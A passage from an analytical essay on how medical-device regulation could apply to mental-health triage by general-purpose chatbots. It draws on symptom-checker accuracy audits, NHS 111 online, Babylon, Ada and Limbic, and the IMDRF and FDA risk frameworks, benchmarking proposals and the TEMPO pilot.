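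The triage function of a general-purpose chatbot would have difficulty qualifying. The chatbot could quote a guideline on assessing suicide risk, but it composes each reply afresh, and a quotation doesn't prove that it followed the guideline when it decided that the user in Brisbane could wait a week. This would be easy to prove for a fixed questionnaire.

The TGA is reconsidering the exclusion. Tracey Duffy, who heads its devices division, explained in The Medical Republic's *Digital mental health tools in TGA crosshairs* that products are generally excluded because they have some other form of oversight or very low risk. Two-thirds of the feedback to the agency favoured ending the exclusion for certain tools, though people who respond to a regulator's consultation are not a representative sample of users. Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation*, a legal commentary on the TGA's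 July 2025 report, interprets the report as finding that the exclusion is no longer appropriate. The report found the wider framework largely adequate for AI.

The agency then ran two surveys, the second of which closed on 13 February 2026. The TGA's *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2025) says the findings may inform a later public consultation, so a change in the law is still some way off. Meanwhile, Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthcare software* that medical software is one of the TGA's 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027.

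Ending the exclusion would mostly affect companies that openly offer mental health tools. The maker of a guideline-based anxiety app would have to meet device rules, while a general-purpose chatbot that made no medical claims could keep answering the same people. Australia would have a problem like the one in Illinois, where the wellness chatbot Ash withdrew and ChatGPT stayed, unless the TGA also examined what general-purpose chatbots do when someone asks them for help.

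## What happened with symptom checkers and triage apps

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask people about their symptoms and advise them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. Many also list possible diagnoses. They spread well before ChatGPT existed. About 13% of adults in Germany had consulted an app for self-diagnosis, according to *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022). Regulators had not settled how to treat these products and mostly took the lightest option. The FDA chose not to enforce device rules against simple checkers, and in Europe most makers could put their product in class I and certify it themselves. General-purpose chatbots now give similar advice under even lighter rules, so symptom checkers are the closest precedent.

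### How often the checkers were right

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic test of these products. It tried 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. A third of the patients needed emergency care, such as for a blood clot in the lung. A third needed a doctor but not urgently, and a third had something like a cold and could look after themselves. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. A researcher not involved in the rating typed the cases into the checkers.

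The checkers gave the right triage advice 57% of the time. They were right about 80% of the emergencies but only 33% of the patients who needed no care, so most of their mistakes were over-escalation. The best checker got 78% of cases right and the worst 33%. One called iTriage always recommended emergency care. A checker that does this gets every emergency right and everyone else wrong, which also comes to 33%, so the overall score doesn't show whether a checker is dangerous or merely overcautious. (One of the study's four authors, Ateev Mehrotra, later co-wrote the proposal to license medical AI much as states license clinicians.)

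Schmieding and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 on 22 checkers, using the same vignettes. They left out phone apps with poor reviews or fewer than 100,000 downloads, which might have been expected to improve the results.

| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of cases triaged correctly | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| Over-escalations for every under-escalation | 2.82 | 1.11 |
| Emergencies missed | About 21% | More than 40% |

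The last two rows leave out checkers that never recommended self-care. The newer group was less cautious, which would have spared some people an unnecessary trip to hospital, but it missed about twice as many emergencies. Five of the eight checkers in both tests had improved, so the overall decline was partly due to which products were sampled. Schmieding and colleagues also compared the checkers with lay people who had judged the same 45 cases. Few checkers were better than the lay people at recognising an emergency or at recognising that someone could stay at home, and none was better at both.

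*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers. Of the six studies that measured triage, five found average accuracy between 49% and 67%, and the sixth found 90% for eight apps on 200 primary-care vignettes. The gap suggests that the sixth study used easier cases or scored the answers more generously. Most of the ten studies also had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) still described the existing safety data as limited and the samples as small.

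None of the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed focused on mental health. They covered topics such as hand injuries, arthritis, eye conditions, HIV and facial pain. They are therefore weak evidence on whether a symptom checker would notice that a sleepless person was suicidal, and no evidence about today's language models, which work quite differently.

### NHS 111 online

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its own checker, NHS 111, a phone line for urgent problems that aren't life-threatening. The NHS added an online version in 2017. Both use a set of algorithms called NHS Pathways, which dates from 2005. The questions start with the most dangerous possibilities and move on to milder ones, so the NHS tells users that a long series of questions usually means the problem is less serious. Every path through the questions ends in a "disposition" (what kind of help the person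 needs and how soon) rather than a diagnosis.

NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* names NHS England as the manufacturer. The English health service therefore accepts that software can be a medical device even if it only directs people to care and never names an illness. This counts against the argument that such advice isn't medical. But as a Class 1 device, the system didn't need an outside body's approval before the NHS used it.

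The safety instructions for NHS Pathways require trained users, so they fit the phone line better than the website. On the phone, a trained adviser reads out the questions and can pass the call to a clinician. Pope (2022) observes in *The remarkable invisibility of NHS 111 online* that patients using the website do that work themselves. The website can still arrange a callback from a nurse, which is a warmer handoff than most chatbots offer.

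NHS 111 online grew quickly. Digital Health's *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch* (2019) reports that about a quarter of online sessions ended with instructions to ring 999 or go to an emergency department, 48% with advice to contact primary care and 13% with self-care advice. By December 2025 the service was completing around 550,000 triages a month, according to NHS Digital's *NHS 111 online*. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues' systematic review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, appeared in August 2019, after the NHS had passed a million online triages.

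In *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,728 people who had used the website and 795 who had phoned. Of the online users, 67.5% said they followed the advice in full, against 88% of callers. Within a week, 31% of online users had contacted no health service, against 16% of callers. People chose which service to use, and those with milder problems may have preferred the website, so the lack of a human adviser may not explain the whole difference. The website did not reduce the number of phone calls.

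NHS 111's online service seems to have worked less well for mental health. A 2015 government review, *NHS 111 service assessment*, recorded that the team expected an online service to appeal to people with mental health issues. In NHS Digital's *Making digital mental health services better* (2021), the service's clinical lead wrote that more people were coming to it with urgent mental health needs, and that they were less satisfied with the outcome than people with physical symptoms. One possible reason is that the website assesses one symptom at a time, from a list of about 120 topics, and tells people with several to pick the most troublesome. For example, someone with both insomnia and hopelessness would have to choose one.

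### Babylon

Babylon was a London company that sold online doctors' appointments and offered a chatbot to decide who needed one. The NHS piloted a version of the app in north London. In *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested*, published in April 2018, the Glasgow doctor McCartney described asking Babylon for its evidence on a new version for children. The company told McCartney it would not respond.

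McCartney also reported that the MHRA would ask Babylon to change its description of the app as "certified as a medical device with the MHRA". The app was in class I, and the MHRA said that its role in registering it was purely administrative. It had recorded that the app existed but had not assessed it. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health care providers in England, had inspected Babylon but had not mentioned whether the app was reliable. The General Medical Council regulates doctors, not software.

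In June 2018 Babylon published a study comparing its software with doctors, and its founder, Ali Parsa, called the two "on par". Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, criticized the study in *Paper Review* (2018). Under the study's schedule, each doctor and the software should have received up to 16 cases, but the results covered 100 cases for the software and about 50 for a typical doctor. Babylon had also not tested whether the differences could be due to chance. That November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong argued in The Lancet that the study was not convincing evidence that the software could do better than doctors (*Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, 2018).

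Meanwhile David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, had been testing Babylon's chatbot and posting the results anonymously on Twitter. MedCity News describes one of his invented patients, a 67-year-old smoker with pain in the centre of the chest. The chatbot suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, when most doctors would think first of a heart attack. Watkins identified himself in February 2020 at a meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine. Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) reports that the company called him a troll and said that people had used its AI millions of times without one patient reporting harm. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, since someone whose heart attack the chatbot missed might die, or might never connect the harm to its advice. Babylon did accept that 20 of his examples were genuine errors.

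Its statement ended with a footnote saying that the tools "provide information only" and do not diagnose. The footnote did not change the chatbot's advice about chest pain. Chatbot companies now include much the same disclaimer with their products.

According to Lintern's *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021), the MHRA began examining the safety complaints in 2018. It met Watkins in October 2020 and afterwards wrote to him, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." In the same letter, it said that planned powers over such software would no longer come into force. MedCity News' *Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice* (2021) explains that this was because Britain left the EU before adopting its stricter device rules, as it had been expected to do. Babylon replied that the MHRA had imposed no penalty and that it was applying for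 certification under the EU rules anyway.

Babylon failed because of financial trouble. In August 2023 it closed its American operations and put much of its British business into administration, and eMed bought the British part the next month, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*.

The affair did make regulators examine triage software more closely. The CQC ran a pilot project with care providers and software suppliers, and concluded that suppliers outside its remit operated with "limited assurance or regulation". It wanted a standard test of triage algorithms so that the NHS could choose the best products. Patient Safety Learning's *CQC calls for NHSE to publish safety test of triage apps* adds that the CQC found the tools' performance varied greatly. Wallace and colleagues went further and asked regulators to put symptom checkers in a higher regulatory class, with independent experts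 reviewing the evidence before anyone could sell one.

In Britain, companies can still sell a symptom checker as a class I medical device on their own declaration. HealthHero does this with *Symptom Assessment* (2025). Its label gives the purpose as "digital clinical triage" by members of the public and warns users not to base medical decisions solely on the results.

### Ada and Limbic Access

Ada, a symptom checker from Berlin, took the stricter route. Ada Health (2022) announced in December 2022 that its software had become a class IIa device under the EU's MDR, which required passing an outside review. The company lists "care navigation and digital triage" among the certified components, along with the symptom questions, so device assessors can evidently examine routing as a function in its own right.

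Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use* describes a product that gives possible conditions, an estimate of how likely each is, and directions to the appropriate level of care. It is for users aged 16 and over who are not in an emergency, so users have to make the first triage decision themselves, such as whether their chest pain is an emergency, before opening the app. Ada Health's *What degree of liability does Ada accept* also advises people not to base health care decisions on Ada's information. A company can therefore accept medical device status and keep its disclaimer. Ada states a medical purpose alongside its disclaimer, whereas OpenAI offers its disclaimer as a reason to think its product has no medical purpose.

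Limbic Access is a chatbot that therapy services in England put on their websites to help people refer themselves for treatment. Surrey and Borders Partnership (2023), an NHS trust, says the chatbot pops up on the site of Mind Matters, which offers counselling and cognitive behavioural therapy, and guides visitors through a referral that then goes to the service. The software also does triage. Limbic's listing on a government purchasing site says it screens patients, directs people elsewhere if the service can't take them, and helps clinicians put high-risk patients first.

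Limbic first obtained the British conformity mark (UKCA) for its chatbot in September 2021, as a class I medical device. The chatbot's device status depended on mental health services using it, according to *Limbic Receives UKCA Certification* (2021). Sixteen months later it moved up to class IIa. Writing for Limbic, Carrington (2023) announced this as the first such certification of an AI mental health chatbot in the world, in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*. By February 2023 a quarter of the NHS's talking therapy services were using it, according to Future Care Capital's *Limbic Access is first AI chatbot to receive medical device certification* (2023).

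Limbic also advertised that the software could predict mental health disorders with 93% accuracy. A tool could be good at recognising that somebody probably has depression but poor at recognising that they are in danger tonight. Limbic's referrals go to a staffed service, which can catch some of those mistakes. If the sleepless user lived in Surrey and wrote to Mind Matters, the message would reach people whose job is to assess it, whereas the same message typed into ChatGPT would normally reach nobody.

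Involving a clinician can also keep generative AI tools in the lowest device class. Accurx's *Smart Triage Questions instructions for use and product label*, from August 2026, describes a class I tool that uses generative AI to ask patients follow-up questions before a health professional decides what they need. The label warns that the AI may ask inappropriate questions and tells patients with urgent problems to call their provider, NHS 111 or 999 instead.

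### How much of this applies to a chatbot

ChatGPT resembles Babylon's chatbot in the ways that matter most for safety. Both advise people on how urgently they need care, usually with nobody to check the advice before they act on it. Self-certification did little to protect people using symptom checkers. Good and bad checkers had the same legal status, and the public had no practical way to tell a product that scored 78% from one that scored 33%. The scrutiny of Babylon came from a cancer specialist working in his own time, a few academics and some reporters.

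This is a reasonable argument for having someone other than the maker review the evidence, but it doesn't show that certified products are more accurate. None of the audits compared checkers by regulatory class, and Schmieding and colleagues finished collecting data two years before Ada's certification. A company with a mediocre product could also pass an assessment of its quality procedures, though an assessor would at least ask for evidence that Babylon didn't have to show anyone in 2018.

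Ada and Limbic Access show that regulators can certify triage tools that have a named purpose. An assessor could check the evidence against Ada's statement of who should use it and for what. Limbic's assessors also knew that its users would come through a therapy service's website. OpenAI has made no such statement of who should use ChatGPT and for what.

Older checkers were easier to examine because their questions were largely fixed in advance. A clinician can follow a path through NHS Pathways and object to the advice at the end. With a language model, a tester would have to run the same vignette many times in different words to learn how often the advice changes. But fixed questions never guaranteed good advice, as the 2015 results show. Babylon's system used links between diseases and symptoms drawn by medical experts, and it still made the mistakes that Watkins found. Open conversation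 also has an advantage for mental health, because a user can mention insomnia and hopelessness in one sentence and the chatbot can ask about both. A good chatbot might well do better than every checker in these audits.

Such results would go out of date quickly. David Wong, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, said of symptom checkers in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that companies can "spin them up and change them very quickly". Schmieding and colleagues finished testing in December 2020 and published in May 2022. After a delay like that, a chatbot audit would probably describe a model that was no longer on sale. Schmieding and colleagues wanted independent testers to audit symptom checkers continuously, which makes even more sense for chatbots.

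Someone who opens a symptom checker already suspects that something is wrong, and every vignette in the 2015 and 2020 tests started from a complaint. A chatbot user may instead ask for help with a resignation letter and mention in the fourth message that there isn't much point in anything. The chatbot first has to detect that triage is needed, which the symptom-checker audits never tested.

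## What device rules would require of a chatbot

Ada and Limbic Access went through an outside assessment. If the FDA or a court decided that ChatGPT's triage was also a device function, despite OpenAI's disclaimer, OpenAI would have to establish how risky that function was, because the FDA asks for more evidence as risk rises. In 2014 an international group of regulators published a grid for rating such risk, and in August 2026 the FDA put another forward for discussion.

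### The 2014 grid

The older grid comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). It covers software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical medical device. A symptom checker on a phone qualifies, while the software that drives an insulin pump does not.

The maker begins by writing a statement of the software's purpose. One part of the statement covers how much weight the software's information has in a decision about care:

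- Software treats or diagnoses if people will act on its information immediately or soon.
- It drives care if its information guides the next test or treatment. The forum puts triage and spotting early signs of illness here.
- It informs care if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting immediate action.

The other part is how serious the person's condition is. In a critical condition, accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. In a serious condition, such action is still important, but there is usually time to notice a mistake. A non-serious condition changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.

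| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential effect on the patient. The EU's version of this grid merges categories I and II into class IIa, so it is stricter for the lowest category.

Two of the forum's rules would raise a chatbot's category. Software for several conditions goes in the highest category that any of them would require, and a serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without a professional's support. The sleepless user who wants a therapist might be exhausted, depressed or suicidal, so the maker would have to use the top row, for critical situations. Excluding suicidal users from the statement of purpose wouldn't help much, because depression alone is probably serious, and without a professional's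 support it would count as critical too.

The forum stressed that its categories are not a regulatory classification, but regulators use the grid as a common vocabulary. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces it. In January 2025 the forum added a longer document, IMDRF (2025), with examples that link a product's features to its risks.

### The FDA's 2026 grid

The first of the two scales in the FDA's discussion paper measures how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring describe four positions on it. Software can give non-directive information, such as a score for someone's risk of a future heart problem, or information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Further along the scale, it can act under a health professional's supervision or entirely alone.

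The second scale rates the harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, though in both cases the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

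Several of the FDA's questions apply to chatbot triage. The agency is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this reasoning resembles the independent-review condition in the exclusion for clinical decision software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, arguing against a general presumption about patient tools, contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The contrast is fair, but the sleepless user is closer to the second case, since they may act on the answer that night without a clinician.

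Conversations can drift towards instructions, so the FDA is considering whether to assess risk over the course of realistic conversations. That would suit a chatbot far better than rating its replies one at a time.

If the FDA also counted over-escalation as a harm, a company could not pass by sending everyone to hospital, as the symptom checker iTriage did. One reason to count it is that over-escalation gradually erodes users' trust. The Chamber agrees that the FDA should count both over-escalation and under-escalation.

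### The six functions on both grids

Neither grid was made for routing people to mental health care, so the placements below are estimates. They assume that each function counts as a device function, which is doubtful for several.

| What the chatbot does for the sleepless user | 2014 category | 2026: independence | 2026: harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the 988 number | II | Non-directive, or action-directing if it urges the user to call | Limited, unless the user needs an ambulance |
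| Lists therapists who take the user's insurance | II | Non-directive | Limited |
| Says whether to get help tonight or next week | III | Action-directing | Severe |
| Puts one therapist forward | II, or III if the choice depends on symptoms | Action-directing | Limited, mostly delay |
| Books Thursday and sends a summary | II, for the summary only | Action-taking | Limited, unless the booking replaces urgent help |
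| Has a notice sent to the user's sister | III or IV | Action-taking | Severe |

Triage rates high on both grids. They differ most clearly on a chatbot that only reports a risk, for example by telling a user that their answers suggest a high risk of suicide and adding nothing. In the 2014 framework, predicting risk counts as driving care, so this reply would be in category III along with "get help tonight". On the FDA's first scale, a risk score is the mildest kind of output, even though a user left with a frightening score and no advice is probably worse off than one who receives an instruction. The harm scale could still raise the reply's overall rating.

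The two scales disagree in the opposite direction about booking an appointment. The 2014 grid rates information, so a reservation barely counts. The FDA's scale treats a reservation as an action and ranks it above telling somebody to go to hospital. The low potential for harm brings the rating back down, and in practice the FDA does not typically regulate AI that handles scheduling (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

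The FDA's scale also has no obvious place for the way chatbot companies supervise these actions, because the supervisor it describes is a health professional. Users approve the appointments a chatbot books, and trained reviewers approve OpenAI's Trusted Contact notices, though the company hasn't said that they are clinicians. This supervision seems safer than full autonomy, but the FDA would have to decide how much credit to give it.

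The notice to the sister ranks high on both grids, but for different reasons. The 2014 framework gives less weight to the notice than to the judgement behind it. That judgement falls in category IV if recognising suicidal talk means detecting a condition, and in category III if it only means spotting early signs. The FDA's scale also counts sending the notice.

The grids also differ in when the rating happens. Under the 2014 framework, a maker rates its product once, based on its statement of purpose, and revisits the category if that statement changes. This doesn't work for a company that hasn't written such a statement. The FDA's idea of assessing realistic conversations could work better when a user begins by asking about insurance and mentions self-harm four messages later.

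### Classes and routes to market

OpenAI's obligations would depend on which of the three classes in US device law its chatbot fell into. A high rating on either grid would not by itself determine those obligations, and Covington's lawyers say it is unclear how the FDA's new grid relates to the classes.

| Class | Risk | Usual route to market | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Usually no FDA review before sale | Registration, and basic controls such as complaint handling |
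| II | Moderate | A 510(k) submission, or a De Novo request for a new type of device | That it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale or, for a new type, that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| III | High | Premarket approval | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally including clinical trials |

To use the 510(k) route, a device needs a "predicate", an existing device with the same intended use. OpenAI would have trouble finding one for a chatbot that judged how soon members of the public needed mental health care, since the digital mental health devices on the market mostly treat people who already have a diagnosis. It would therefore probably have to make a De Novo request and persuade the FDA that the risk was moderate. If the request failed, the chatbot's triage would remain in class III.

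A successful De Novo request would create a predicate that Google, Microsoft and other companies could use. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." The first company to apply would pay for the evidence, and its competitors could then take the easier route.

Device makers must also normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. If triage in ChatGPT were a device function, OpenAI would have to assess whether its advice may have contributed to a user's suicide, and report it if so. Adam's Law in California, by comparison, requires the company to tell a parent, and only when the user was a child.

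### An examination for the chatbot

Ordinary device software accepts a limited range of inputs, so its maker can test a representative sample of them. The FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI. Instead, it is considering a competency assessment modelled on how clinicians qualify, with an examination followed by a test under realistic conditions. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency would evaluate the product people use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". For ChatGPT, that would include its memory, personality settings and crisis messages as well as the underlying model.

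The examination is called benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements from which the FDA would choose according to the device's purpose and risk. The first is recognising danger and escalating. Testers would measure how long the chatbot takes to escalate as a situation gets worse, whether it reassures people too readily, and how often it errs in each direction. Others would be useful for mental health too:

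- Testers would check whether emotional manipulation or a long conversation can push the chatbot outside its intended role. Refusing too much would also count as a failure.
- They would repeat and reword the same case to see whether the advice changes.
- They would compare performance across dialects, accents and levels of literacy.
- They would check whether the chatbot asks follow-up questions or settles too early on an explanation.

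A tester could run the sleepless user's message through all of these. One version might replace the statement that things feel hopeless with "I'm done", and another might end with a joke.

The FDA also describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, because examination results don't establish how a product will perform with real people. A maker could test the device on past patient inputs, run it in the background without letting it affect care, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case.

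A chatbot is harder to test in the background than software that reads X-rays, which a hospital can run silently while radiologists carry on as usual. A chatbot user's next message depends on the last reply, so a silent version could be tested on one message at a time but not on a whole conversation, which would have gone differently with its replies. Testing with actors would avoid this problem, though they would have to play people who mention their distress only in passing.

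The other difficulty is sample size. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample would need about 200,000 users to include 300 of them. If the chatbot answered all 300 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual level of statistical confidence, which would mean 15,000 of the 1.5 million such users each week. A company could find cases more easily with its own detector, but the sample would then leave out the people the detector misses, who matter most. The FDA asked for advice on sample sizes, and Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge.

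Someone must also decide what the right answer was. For questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The judges would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics reads the paper as allowing another language model to be a judge on the same terms, which would make frequent testing much cheaper. A language model could work for checking whether a chatbot mentioned 988. It is riskier for the sleepless user, because a judge trained on text similar to the chatbot's might miss the same warning sign.

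The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability, and would rather have the FDA test specific tasks under defined conditions. This is a sensible way to test triage in a general-purpose chatbot, provided the task includes noticing distress in a conversation about something else. Lenz raises the more basic objection that a maker normally derives its pass mark from its design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software whose answers vary.

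The approach resembles the proposal to license medical AI as states license clinicians, but the FDA would judge a product against its intended use, not grant it permission to practise. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The agency mentions repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual decline in performance.

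Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device makers, who would save money, but its argument fits chatbots well because a model may be out of date before a long trial ends. Lenz is more sceptical, because the FDA has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them, and because some kinds of monitoring might need new legal powers.

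The trade is less attractive for mental health triage, because a reviewer who reads a conversation can judge the advice but usually can't learn whether the user called anyone or came to harm that night. Monitoring would catch a chatbot that had stopped mentioning crisis lines, but it would be much worse at catching one whose advice read well and didn't help.

It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the FDA might share the work among developers, health care institutions, payers and standards bodies. That is plausible for hospital software, but no institution checks the software a person uses at home, so nearly all of the work would fall to the chatbot company. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working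 well, but that "that's not always happening".

### A model that changes often and serves every purpose

Device makers ordinarily need to consider whether each significant change requires a new submission. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first plans around 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. The FDA could let a chatbot maker try such a plan before the agency writes a general policy.

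A chatbot company can't describe next year's model in advance. Hall Render says that changes to the underlying model, the instructions it receives and the sources it searches may not fit the rules. A company could more easily commit to a test than to a specific change. It might promise to rerun the triage benchmark on every new version and hold back any that missed more emergencies than the last. Even an update meant to improve the code a general-purpose chatbot writes would have to pass, because the same model is used to judge whether someone is in danger. If a version failed, OpenAI would have to either delay it for everyone or keep an older model for distressed users.

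A small company whose therapy app runs on another firm's model may not know when the model changes. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, where the developer would confidentially tell the agency about the model's design, training data, known failures and planned updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the arrangement to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company.

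The FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file would also do little for ChatGPT, since OpenAI already knows about its own model. OpenAI could even end up supplying detailed safety information about a model for other companies' regulated apps while offering the same model to the public in an unregulated chatbot.

The FDA asks separate questions about agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps and use other software. These questions matter more as chatbots begin to book appointments. Care coordination and patient outreach may not be device functions, but clinically significant actions could be. One of the ten benchmarking elements covers whether an agent notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. For example, a user can cancel an appointment but can't take back a summary of their suicidal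 thoughts that has already reached a stranger, or a notice that their sister has read.

The hardest requirement may be staying within scope, because people can use ChatGPT for almost anything. A company could build a separate triage component. When the main chatbot detected distress, it would pass the conversation to a fixed set of questions with its own stated purpose and test results. The FDA and clinicians could examine this component much as they examine a symptom checker. But the main chatbot would still have to detect the distress, so the step where failure is most dangerous might remain outside the regulated device.

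### What the FDA has authorised, and the TEMPO pilot

UpDoc's conversational assistant, an American product with a similar design, helps patients manage medication between visits, and the company's founders had earlier led a Stanford trial of a voice assistant for adjusting insulin doses, according to IntuitionLabs. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow function of the product for use under a clinician's supervision, and describes the product as a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol.

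Yet a spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both accounts could be true if the agency considers UpDoc's product non-generative because its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol, though the spokesperson did not say so. Either way, no company has shown what evidence the FDA would accept for a language model that judges psychiatric urgency.

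A pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) is the closest the FDA has come to gathering that evidence. It lets selected companies offer devices before authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits the pilot to devices used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment for conditions that include depression and anxiety, and excludes devices that present a potential for serious risk. Companies can take part only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards better outcomes. The FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later with the data they collect.

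The FDA plans to take about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas for its pilot. By late August 2026 it had chosen four companies, two of them in mental health. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, care providers must also obtain enhanced consent from patients who use a pilot device.

Limbic, whose referral chatbot has British device certification, is testing Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice agent phones Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety and gives them 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents to get into the pilot, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The other company in the pilot, SonderMind, offers an app for adults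 who are also receiving therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is contraindicated for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot devices are effective for these uses, so selection for TEMPO does not mean that a product works. The pilot may produce good data on AI therapy for people who already have a clinician, but it will produce little on the sleepless user, who has none and might be among those SonderMind's label excludes. ChatGPT could not join on these terms, because OpenAI cannot keep suicidal people from using a product that anyone can open.

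### What the commenters asked for

RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. One dispute is about who should be accountable for a device's performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA it should be technology companies, because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. With a general-purpose chatbot, there is no doctor to share the responsibility, so the groups' argument applies even more clearly.

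Business groups worry more about the grid's legal weight. The Chamber supports using it to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs. It objects to using the grid as an unofficial new set of device classes or as an automatic trigger for a particular route to market. It also asks for worked examples so that companies rate similar products the same way. The request is reasonable, because someone else could defend a different rating for half of the placements in the table above.

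Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported after a 2024 advisory meeting that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. AdvaMed later opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices, according to MedTech Dive, and preferred to rely on the quality rules that makers already follow. Under those rules, Lenz explains, makers must retest a released device when they change its design. But a chatbot's performance can also drift without a design change, for instance because users start describing their distress in new ways, and a company that followed the quality rules might not notice.

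Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants the FDA to oversee chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper doesn't propose that, and the first relevant guidance to arrive may be even narrower. In September the FDA's device centre was preparing a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but the health department did not tell MedTech Dive whether the agency was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health.

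## Do chatbots send people to the right place, and do people go?

How much regulation a chatbot's triage needs depends partly on how often the triage is wrong. Since early 2026 researchers have published several large tests of this. In most, they typed invented cases into chatbots and compared the advice with doctors' answers. Far fewer researchers have followed real people to see whether they acted on the advice, for example by calling a crisis line or seeing a therapist.

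### The test of ChatGPT Health

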